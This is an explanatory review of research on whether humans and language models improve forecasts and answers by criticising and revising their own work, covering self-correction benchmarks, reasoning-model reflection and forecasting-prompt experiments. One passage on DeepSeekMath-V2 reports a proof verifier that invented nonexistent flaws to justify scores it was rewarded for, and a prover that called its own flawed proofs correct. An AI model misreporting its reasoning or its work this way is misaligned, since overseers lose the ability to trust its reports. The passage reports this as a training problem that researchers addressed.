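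Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied how forecasters in the same tournaments changed their minds, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. They reported in 2020 that the most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Weaker forecasters tended to confirm their first forecast or to make rare, large revisions.

People who revised their forecasts in small steps owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, and someone whose first forecast is good has less reason to move far from it. Their results therefore don't show that small steps make a forecaster accurate. People who updated often also looked at more information, and a poor forecaster who made frequent, small revisions without that information might only make the same mistake more slowly. The analysis linked smaller revisions to the benefit of the training, which is some evidence that they play a causal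 role, but the experiment did not assign people to revise by different amounts.

Forecasters' written explanations come closer to showing whether they consider opposing arguments. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to score these explanations for dialectical complexity, which is how far the writer acknowledges conflicting considerations and tries to reconcile them. The best forecasters scored higher and referred more often to comparable past cases. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made people's explanations more like those of the best forecasters. This is better evidence than simply comparing good and bad forecasters, but training could have changed people's writing and their accuracy independently.

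*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters among 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The best wrote longer justifications (69 words and punctuation marks on average, against 47), quoted outside sources more often, and expressed uncertainty more often. A program given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

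Zong and colleagues found that "However" at the start of a sentence and "it seems unlikely" were among the phrases that most strongly indicated a good forecaster. "However" often introduces an opposing argument, but "it seems unlikely" is a hedge that would fit almost any forecast. They did not measure whether a justification contained a specific argument against the forecast, or whether writing one had changed the forecast. Their results show that good forecasters write differently, but not that poor forecasters would improve by writing the same way.

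### Several estimates from a language model

If a person's second estimate can improve on the first, a language model might benefit from giving several. Jhang (2026) tested this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The main experiment covered six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model gave either a single number or five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. Jhang then took the weighted average of the five. The tasks tested for familiar biases, such as anchoring, hindsight bias and neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with).

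In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and gave the probability that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single answer was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The averaging identity also holds for five estimates, with their variance replacing a quarter of the squared gap. The variance here is small, so averaging would improve the expected Brier score by less than 0.0002 over picking one of the five at random according to their weights.

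Jhang planned 45 tests in advance. Eleven confirmed an effect of the five-estimate format in the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than the smallest size Jhang had decided was worth caring about, and it was harmful. When the prompt revealed that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell further short of 100% with five estimates than with one. Averaging cannot cancel this error, because no estimate can be above 100% to balance those below it.

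In a later experiment in the study, Jhang measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights increased the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points. Once a model had written its estimates and weights, using the weights rather than ignoring them changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself must have changed the models' estimates.

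The five estimates were not independent, because the model wrote them in one reply and could see the earlier ones. The tasks were also not forecasts of real events, and the format did not require reasons against any of the estimates. The results therefore give reason not to assume that more estimates mean less bias, but they are only indirect evidence about self-critique in forecasting. Separate runs of a model would be closer to Vul and Pashler's experiment, but averaging them would still leave any bias that the runs share, as it did with the casino players' repeated guesses.

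## Language models correcting their own answers in mathematics and reasoning

A mathematics problem has a known answer, so researchers can immediately check whether a second attempt is better than the first. Most research on language models criticising their own work has therefore used mathematics and reasoning tests. In 2023, this research produced two seemingly contradictory results.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it. The model repeated the last two steps up to four times, or until the feedback identified no more faults. The prompts included examples of feedback that named a particular fault and a remedy, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula. Over seven tasks, the method raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's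 revised dialogue replies to its original ones 75% of the time, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27% to 36%.

Mathematics was the exception, with the three models gaining between 0 and 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain was above 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also compared specific feedback with generic feedback, such as advice to make a program more efficient. ChatGPT optimised 27.5% of programs with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none. When the task was to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion, the scores were 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. So the content of a criticism can matter, at least for writing and code, where a first draft can usually be improved.

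### An answer key that told the model when to stop

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier successes in reasoning had depended on the answer key. The experimenters had checked each attempt against the key and let the model retry only wrong answers, so accuracy could rise but never fall. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of review with and without the key.

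| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, stopping when right | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The commonsense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options, using the answer key to know when to stop, two rounds would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its accuracy to 87.9%. Its actual accuracy was only slightly higher, at 89.7%, so the answer key could account for nearly all of the gain.

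Without the answer key, the models were bad at judging whether an answer needed changing. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer biases it towards a different one. The wrong options in the commonsense test all have some connection to the question, so a model can always switch to a plausible alternative.

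Huang and colleagues found two more unfair comparisons. In the first, a debate among several copies of a model beat a single answer, but the debate used many answers. When both methods used nine answers, a majority vote among independent answers scored 88.2% on school mathematics and a debate scored 83.0%. The second comparison involved a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. The feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the original prompt, ChatGPT's first attempts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. A forecasting experiment could have the same flaw if its critique prompt mentioned base rates and its first prompt did not.

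Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. Correction did work when the model had dependable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when developers had trained it on large amounts of correction data. It also worked on some unusually favourable tasks, including ones where the model can check parts of the answer separately. Finding errors seemed harder than fixing them. Kamoi and colleagues also argue that a fair test of self-correction must start from the best first answer the system can produce. Letting a system search the web only during its review makes the test unfair, because the system could have searched before answering.

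### Right answers kept and wrong answers repaired

A review can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones, and the change in accuracy depends on both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separated the two. If a is the initial accuracy, k the share of right answers that the model keeps, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

accuracy after review = a × k + (1 − a) × r.

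If a model starts at 70% accuracy and self-correction keeps 90% of its right answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones, it ends at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Starting from 50%, it would rise to 55% at the same two rates. The break-even initial accuracy is r/(1 − k + r), where k is the share of right answers kept and r is the share of wrong answers repaired. Here it is two thirds. At the same repair rate, a model with higher initial accuracy must keep a larger share of its right answers to avoid a net loss.

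Yang and colleagues measured these rates by asking models the same question again. Some of their results are below. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, BoolQ | 65.5% | 93.9% | 41.5% | 75.9% |
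| DeepSeek 7B, BoolQ | 57.8% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, BoolQ | 80.5% | 87.8% | 40.6% | 78.6% |

A model that reversed its yes-or-no answers at random would reverse the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. DeepSeek 7B reversed 1.2% of each. GPT-4 Turbo reversed 40.6% of its wrong answers and only 12.2% of its right ones, so its reversals were far from random. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

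Changing the prompt mostly raised one rate and lowered the other. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29% to 49%, averaged over three tests, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91% to 68%. The model became more willing to change its answers but no better at choosing which ones to change. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect on both rates. For school mathematics, the equation gives an accuracy of 69% after the prompt to look for errors, compared with 78% after simply asking again.

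### Reasoning models that check their own work

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In this reasoning, called a chain of thought, a model often reaches an answer and then continues with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) investigated what this extra checking achieves, defining reflection as everything in the chain of thought after the first candidate answer.

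Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models, the largest being DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of competition mathematics problems. They collected 3,427 rollouts, or complete runs on a problem, for each model. Another language model then marked every line where the reasoning reached a candidate answer. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with about 94% of them. Kang and colleagues then compared each candidate with the next to see whether the reflection between them had confirmed the earlier answer, corrected it or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

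More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, whether or not it was right. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens (the words and pieces of words it writes) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Reflection was more useful than these figures suggest. Most first answers were right, so most reflections ought to have confirmed them. On the easiest set, MATH-500, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B rose from 92.2% at its first candidate answer to 97.4% at its final one, eliminating two thirds of its errors. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, it rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%. When Kang and colleagues made the same model stop at its first candidate, it used 30% fewer tokens but its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, so the checking had helped somewhat. Although the gain from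 first to final answer was larger on MATH-500, stopping early lowered accuracy more on AIME 2024, by 4.2 points compared with 3.0.

Training a model on reflective text still made it better. Kang and colleagues took rollouts that reached the correct answer more than six times and cut them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection.

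Kang and colleagues argue that a rollout with more reflection contains several routes to the same solution, so a model trained on it learns more ways to approach a problem and uses them before it reaches its first answer. Their next experiment fits this explanation. Varying the share of training examples in which reflection corrected a mistake from 0% to 100% made no consistent difference to accuracy or to how often the models corrected their errors. In two other models, reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers, by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

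Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, classified the steps in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and examined what it did after giving an answer. Its checks at that stage fixed only five wrong answers, all by correcting the format. Checks by QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checking repeated earlier reasoning, and the models rarely looked for possible causes of an error.

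Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off at the error and prompted the model to consider causes, alternatives and a change of strategy. The model then solved 43 of the 62 (69%). However, the researchers already knew that all 62 answers were wrong, the same advantage that had inflated the results Huang and colleagues criticised. They did not test the prompt on right answers or report how many of the 62 a plain second attempt would have solved. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 92% of the study's main problems. At that accuracy, a prompt that corrected 69% of wrong answers would still lower overall accuracy if it also made more than about 6% of right answers wrong.

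A plain second attempt can do about as well as one guided by self-critique. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, without copying existing ones. Three language models judged the results. The models then had to explain why the rejected questions had failed, write advice for themselves, and try again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models retried only rejected questions. Of the three kinds of advice, only a full explanation did better than simply trying again, and in six of the eight models that difference was not significant.

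When a new attempt failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time. A model could correctly write that it must not copy a published puzzle and then copy the same puzzle again. However, most failures were of a few common kinds, so chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of 75%, and the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The success of plain retrying is better evidence against the models' self-criticism.

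### Training a model to find its own errors

Developers can train models to correct themselves, but training them to imitate successful corrections does not work well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of competition problems. It solved 52.6% on its first attempt and only 41.4% after reviewing its work. After they trained it to imitate successful corrections, its accuracy still fell by 14 percentage points on review. Other mixtures of training examples stopped the fall but produced a gain of at most 1.8 points. With one mixture, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

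Training by imitation failed for two reasons. A model can match most of the training text by writing a good first answer and then repeating it with superficial edits. The examples also contained errors that an earlier version of the model made. As training went on, the model got better at repairing those errors but worse at repairing its own.

This may explain why Silver, Sun and colleagues, in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), reached a more hopeful conclusion. They planted errors in the reasoning of several models and found that the models often corrected them. But a planted error is usually one that the model would not have made, so the model already knows enough to recognise it. Its own mistakes are more likely to come from something it does not know or consistently gets wrong.

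Kumar and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the first stage, they rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the model could not earn the reward just by improving its first attempt. In the second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improvement between them. Review lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after it. This is a gain of 15.6 points, but a model that never changed its answers would have gained 11.2 points.

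Rewarding correct verdicts can also teach a model to invent its reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to check mathematical proofs, since a proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning. They first rewarded it for matching the scores that mathematicians gave. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score while describing a flaw that was not there. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on that check too. The second model's average rating of the quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate.

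When the model that wrote the proofs had to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based about a quarter of its reward on how accurately it assessed its own work, so that admitting an error earned more reward than denying it. The proofs then improved over as many as seven rounds of revision based on the model's own reviews. With a much larger search, in which the same model wrote and checked many proofs, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

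Learning to check solutions may help a model solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as accurately as models trained to produce solutions, and sometimes more accurately, with shorter reasoning. *FABSVer* (2026) describes a more efficient way to train both solving and checking, which worked at three model sizes.

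### Results from 2026

Newer experiments show larger gains from prompting alone, but mainly where a model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Reviewing their answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

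The gains were smaller and less reliable on other tasks. Stav and colleagues had language models rate how easily a solver could check the answers in each part of a broad reasoning test. Parts with easier-to-check answers tended to show larger gains from review (a correlation of 0.65). Parts that scored low on both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning needed, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on 99% of turns, and its score fell.

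On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, review raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy from 16.5% to 23.5%, even though the model kept only 48% of its right answers and repaired 19% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model had few right answers to lose. By the equation for kept and repaired answers, a model that started at 50% would fall to about 34% at the same rates. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with extra independent attempts, so some of the gains may have come from having another try.

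Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, many of them small or older. Reviewing their own answers lowered the models' accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, all five review instructions tested lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

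In one of Zhang's largest gains, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17% to 43% on school mathematics, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71% for its predecessor on the same test before any review. The 17% probably reflects the set-up of the experiment more than the model's ability. If so, much of the gain came from a poor starting point.

Zhang also trained a simple program to decide whether to request a review, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. On BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 81% to 72%, while selective review raised it to 86%. This result is tentative because Zhang could not confirm in every case that the program had been tuned without the test questions. On other tasks, the program sometimes blocked nearly all the useful corrections.

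The errors that stronger models make may be harder for them to correct. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. They also solve the easier problems, so their remaining errors come from harder ones.

### From answers to degrees of belief

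A forecaster cannot check a probability by substituting it back into a formula, because nothing available on the day of the forecast can show that 80% is right. A model can still check its work for errors such as a misread deadline, a miscount of past cases, or probabilities for rival candidates that add up to more than 100%. The results on checkable tasks give some reason to expect self-critique to catch such errors, but much less reason to expect it to improve the model's judgement of how much weight each consideration deserves.

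Probability forecasts can't be judged by counting right answers kept and wrong ones repaired, because an 80% forecast is not necessarily wrong when the event fails to happen. If the true chance is q and a forecaster lowers a forecast from p to p − d, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, changes by d² − 2d(p − q). The revision is an improvement when d is between zero and 2(p − q). For example, if the forecast is 80% and the true chance is 70%, any revised forecast between 60% and 80% is better than the original. An objection can therefore be useful even if the forecaster misjudges how much weight to give it, whereas someone reviewing a yes-or-no answer can only keep it or reverse it.

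When GPT-4 Turbo reviewed its answers on BoolQ, the original answer had been right 55% of the time in cases where it reversed the answer and 86% of the time where it kept it. Most of the reversals were therefore mistakes, but lowering confidence in those answers would have been reasonable. Assigning every original answer the average probability of being right, 80.5%, gives an expected Brier score of 0.157. Assigning 55% to the answers it reversed and 86% to those it kept gives 0.143, which is better. The review lowered accuracy, but it could have improved probability estimates if someone had measured the two rates on other questions beforehand.

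A model's tendency to change an answer just because it was asked to review it probably carries over to forecasting, where it would be harder to notice. A model that abandons a correct answer to a mathematics problem has clearly made an error, but one that goes from 80% to 70% after writing a vague objection looks sensibly cautious. The mathematics results also don't establish how often reasoning leaves a forecast unchanged, and measuring that requires experiments on forecasts.

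The training methods are harder to transfer to forecasting because they depend on a reliable way to mark each attempt. Resolved questions can supply outcomes, but a single outcome is a poor guide to whether a revision was wise. Over many questions, rewarding improvement would favour good objections, but it would also reward an overconfident model for moving every forecast towards 50%. Checking the reasons themselves, as Shao and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. An expert can confirm that a court has scheduled a hearing for after the deadline, but not whether that should lower the forecast by 25 points or by 60.

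## Prompts that tell a model to criticise its forecast

In the largest test of self-critique prompts on forecasts, Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a percentage. They registered their plan in advance and used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. With every prompt, each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, the benchmark used for the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended, and the models could not look anything up.

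Several of the prompts tell the model to produce some form of argument against its forecast. The self-critique prompt tells the model to review its reasoning and adds, "If you find a mistake, explain why it is incorrect". The premortem prompt tells it to "Imagine two scenarios and analyse how they unfolded", one in which the event has happened and one in which it has not. A third prompt tells the model to "generate a list of pros and cons" before answering, and a fourth to "Simulate a 3 turn debate between two sides who disagree".

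For each question and language model, Schoenegger and colleagues took the Brier score with each prompt and subtracted the score with the plain request (the control). They then estimated each prompt's average effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between language models. A negative number means the prompt improved accuracy.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
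|---|---|---|
| Control (plain request) | 13.4 points | – |
| Self-critique | 16.5 points | −0.004 |
| Premortem | 15.4 points | −0.008 |
| Pros and cons | 15.2 points | −0.009 |
| Simulated debate | 13.9 points | −0.003 |
| Simulated dialogue between a yes-sayer and a no-sayer | 13.9 points | +0.009 |
| "consider if anything was overlooked" | 14.9 points | −0.005 |
| Warning against overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
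| Step-by-step reasoning, no review | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| "Take a deep breath" | 14.6 points | −0.005 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both were harmful. With 37 comparisons, about two would pass the usual threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They seem to have done so twice, because the p-values they report as uncorrected match their other figures only if they already include the correction. This doesn't change the result for the self-critical prompts, whose effects aren't significant even without any correction.

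Each estimate is uncertain by about 0.011 either way, so the true effect of the self-critique prompt could plausibly be anything from an improvement of 0.015 to a loss of 0.007. The statistical recalibration in *AI forecasting in 2026* improved tournament bots' scores by 0.016. Self-critique looks unlikely to produce a gain that large for these models, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain half that size.

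### Bolder forecasts without better scores

The self-critique prompt, which asks for errors and omissions, made forecasts more extreme. They averaged 16.5 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 points for the control. The review probably wasn't the cause, because the step-by-step prompt, which asks for reasoning but no review, moved forecasts slightly further, to 17.2 points from 50%.

The two prompts open with nearly the same instruction, so comparing them is the closest the experiment comes to testing the review itself. Step-by-step reasoning improved the Brier score by 0.011, and reasoning with a review improved it by 0.004. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the review helped.

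Bolder forecasts are not necessarily worse. If p is the forecast and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the squared error can be split up as

(p − o)² = ¼ + (p − ½)² − 2(p − ½)(o − ½).

The term (p − ½)² raises the Brier score as a forecast moves away from 50%, whatever happens. The last term lowers the score when the forecast leans towards what did happen. The averages and spreads that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply that (p − ½)² averaged about 0.036 for the control and 0.055 for the self-critique prompt. If the extra distance from 50% had been unrelated to the outcomes, the Brier score would have worsened by about 0.018, which is more than the margin of error allows. The more extreme forecasts must have leaned the right way often enough to offset this increase. Again, step-by-step reasoning did the same without any review.

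### Two prompts that did harm

Propose-evaluate-select is one of the more self-critical prompts on the list. It tells the model to generate five candidate answers with reasoning, weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each, and select the most promising. Its forecasts were bolder than the control's, which should account for about 0.015 of the 0.033 loss, according to the formula above. The rest came from favouring the wrong outcome more often.

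Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that these models struggle to propose and evaluate competing predictions at the same time. Another possible reason is that the last step tells the model to pick the "most promising" of its five estimates and drop the others, when averaging them would usually be safer. "Most promising" is also an odd standard for a probability, since an estimate of 85% may seem better than one of 55% simply because it is more decisive.

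The Bayesian prompt asks for a starting probability based on history, then an updated probability after each piece of specific information. Its forecasts were the boldest, at 19.9 points from 50%. If the extra boldness was worthless, the expected loss was about 0.027. The actual loss was 0.030, so the models seem to have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Double counting could explain this. Suppose a party is ahead in the polls, its rival has just lost a donor, and commentators expect it to win. The commentators have seen the polls, and the donor may have left because of them. A model that updates fully on each point will end up much too confident.

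Jhang's experiments fit both results. On base-rate problems, asking for extra candidates and weights increased the error, while a short worked calculation brought it close to the minimum. Those problems state every number the calculation needs, but a forecaster has to make up most of them, so correct arithmetic may only make a guess look more authoritative.

### A less strict test

Schoenegger and colleagues also planned a simpler analysis, which averages the roughly 390 differences for each prompt as if they were independent. Some of the self-critical prompts look better in this analysis. The pros-and-cons prompt improves the Brier score by 0.014 and the premortem by 0.013, and both effects are significant before correction for the number of tests. The effects of self-critique (0.009) and the simulated debate (0.008) are still not significant.

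The differences are not independent, however. Four models answered the same 100 questions, and when one forecast an event badly, the others probably did too. All 37 comparisons also share one set of control forecasts, so if those were slightly worse than usual by chance, almost every other prompt would look good. This may have happened, because the control scored worse in 25 of the 37 comparisons. Telling the model to take a deep breath improved the score by 0.009, the same as self-critique. That result was also significant before correction, as was the result of telling the model to repeat the question.

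These two instructions serve as controls because neither gives the model a reason to doubt its forecast. A self-critique prompt has to outperform them before we can attribute any improvement to its content, and none of the four quoted prompts clearly does.

Only three prompts kept a significant improvement after correction in the simpler analysis. Two of them ask how often similar events have happened. The third, Step-Back, tells the model to state a high-level principle that could guide its reasoning and then give a probability. Schoenegger and colleagues describe it in their discussion as encouraging a model to critically reassess its initial forecast, but the prompt contains no such instruction, so its result is not evidence for self-critique.

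### Longer prompts and reasoning models

In a second study on the same 100 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the more successful instructions from the first study, and others came from prompt-writing tools or from earlier research on forecasting.

One of these, the "Yes vs. No" prompt, comes much closer to real self-critique than anything in the first study. The model has to do the following:

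1. Rephrase and expand the question.
2. Give reasons why the answer might be no, and rate their strength.
3. Do the same for yes.
4. Weigh the considerations together.
5. Write down an initial probability.
6. Judge whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and look for anything it has not considered.
7. Give a final probability.

The Brier score was 0.004 worse than the control's, well within the margin of error. In the simpler analysis, it was 0.004 better. This prompt does make the model commit to a number before reviewing it, but the published results compare only the final forecasts with the control. They don't show whether step 6 changed the initial probability, let alone improved it.

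A prompt written by superforecasters clearly worsened the score, by 0.023. It has the model give initial odds, then two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, then new odds given each statement, and finally a considered forecast. These forecasts averaged 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between about 41% and 45%. Perhaps imagining developments that would lead to the event made it seem more likely, even if those developments were unlikely.

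The combined prompts had an unfair advantage because the researchers built them from instructions that had done well on these same questions. Even so, most of the earlier gains disappeared. Starting from a base rate and reasoning step by step had each improved the score by 0.011 in the first study, but a prompt with both instructions made no difference. A prompt that combined the premortem with a similar scenario exercise scored 0.004 worse than the control. One would expect this if some of the first study's better results had been luck. The estimates pool all six models, and Schoenegger and colleagues describe the effects as largely the same with the reasoning models included.

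### What these experiments could have missed

For some of the questions, a critique had very little chance of improving the forecast. One asked whether the average temperature at the airport of Clermont-Ferrand, in France, would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. A model with no weather report can object that the weather is changeable, but it can't improve on a forecast based on the season. Questions about share prices and interest rates over a week or so are similar. An average that includes such questions would dilute any benefit on others, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024.

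The lack of news probably matters more. According to the retrieval account from psychology, thinking of objections helps when a person knows something relevant but hasn't used it. These models knew nothing about the months just before the events, and the decisive facts often come from those months. A model given ten recent articles could overlook one and notice it on review, so the result for models without articles may not apply to models that have them.

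Metaculus' *Analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting* describes an experiment that gave the forecasting models news. A program started with the prompt that Metaculus used for its tournament bots and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on it. The program scored these on 112 questions, then altered and combined the best. After 100 prompts, it tested the best ones on 230 other questions. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on red and blue teaming, in which one side attacks a position and the other defends it.

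| Model | Metaculus's usual prompt | Best prompts found for that model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 and 19.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 and 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 and 18.1 |

Higher scores are better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0, and the maximum on these questions was 38.8. The two prompts found for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with them.

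GPT-4.1's result is the most encouraging for prompted criticism, although the margins of error overlap. But the questions had not resolved yet, so the score measures agreement with Metaculus's human forecasters rather than accuracy. The score is also logarithmic, which penalises overconfidence heavily. If the human forecast is 80%, an answer of 80% has an expected score of 28 points, and an answer of 99% has an expected score of -34. Asking the model to criticise its forecast could therefore raise its average score just by preventing a few answers like 99%. The published margins of error suggest this may have happened, since GPT-4.1's scores varied less from question to question with the optimised prompts than with the usual one. A comparison with forecasts made less extreme by a fixed formula would have shown whether criticism did anything more.

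The usual prompt already asked for one scenario that leads to yes and one that leads to no, so the prompts with red and blue teaming were compared with one that already included some opposing argument. That makes their gain more impressive. But the winning prompts were long and differed from the usual one in many ways, and the experiment did not test the teaming separately.

Similar prompts haven't helped newer models much either. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 predict the results of economics studies. One alternative prompt asked them to consider the relevant literature as a structured set of comparable cases, and another asked them to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither systematically improved accuracy. The two prompts use base rates and scenarios, the approaches that had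 looked most promising in 2024, though neither asks the model for objections to its forecast.

### When giving reasons raises the forecast

Asking a model for reasons can also push its forecasts in one direction. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from an internal prediction market at Google. The model gave consistently higher probabilities when they told it to write a rationale before its answer than when it just answered.

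This matters for any experiment on self-critique, because a critique is also text written before an answer. If writing alone raises the forecast, a revised forecast may be higher for reasons unrelated to the critique's argument. Pratt and colleagues raised the average forecast from 25% to 40% with an even simpler change. They reworded each event as its opposite, asked for the probability of that, and subtracted the answer from 100%, which is logically the same question.

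They also tested a "Both Sides" strategy, in which the model first considered what would make the event more likely and what would make it less likely. On 78 events, about a quarter of which happened, this worsened the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.155.

| Strategy | All events | Events that happened | Events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 |
| Both sides | 0.155 | 0.341 | 0.091 |
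| Break the event into steps | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.173 |

Pratt and colleagues argue that the strategies scored worse only because they raised probabilities on a set of events that mostly did not happen, not because they made the model a worse forecaster. That fits the strategy of breaking events into steps, which did better on the events that happened and worse on the rest. It fits "Both Sides" less well, because a general rise in probabilities should have improved the score on events that happened, and that score did not change. With only about 20 such events, the lack of improvement could be bad luck, but the figures show no benefit from "Both Sides" either. PaLM 2's training data ended in July 2022, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

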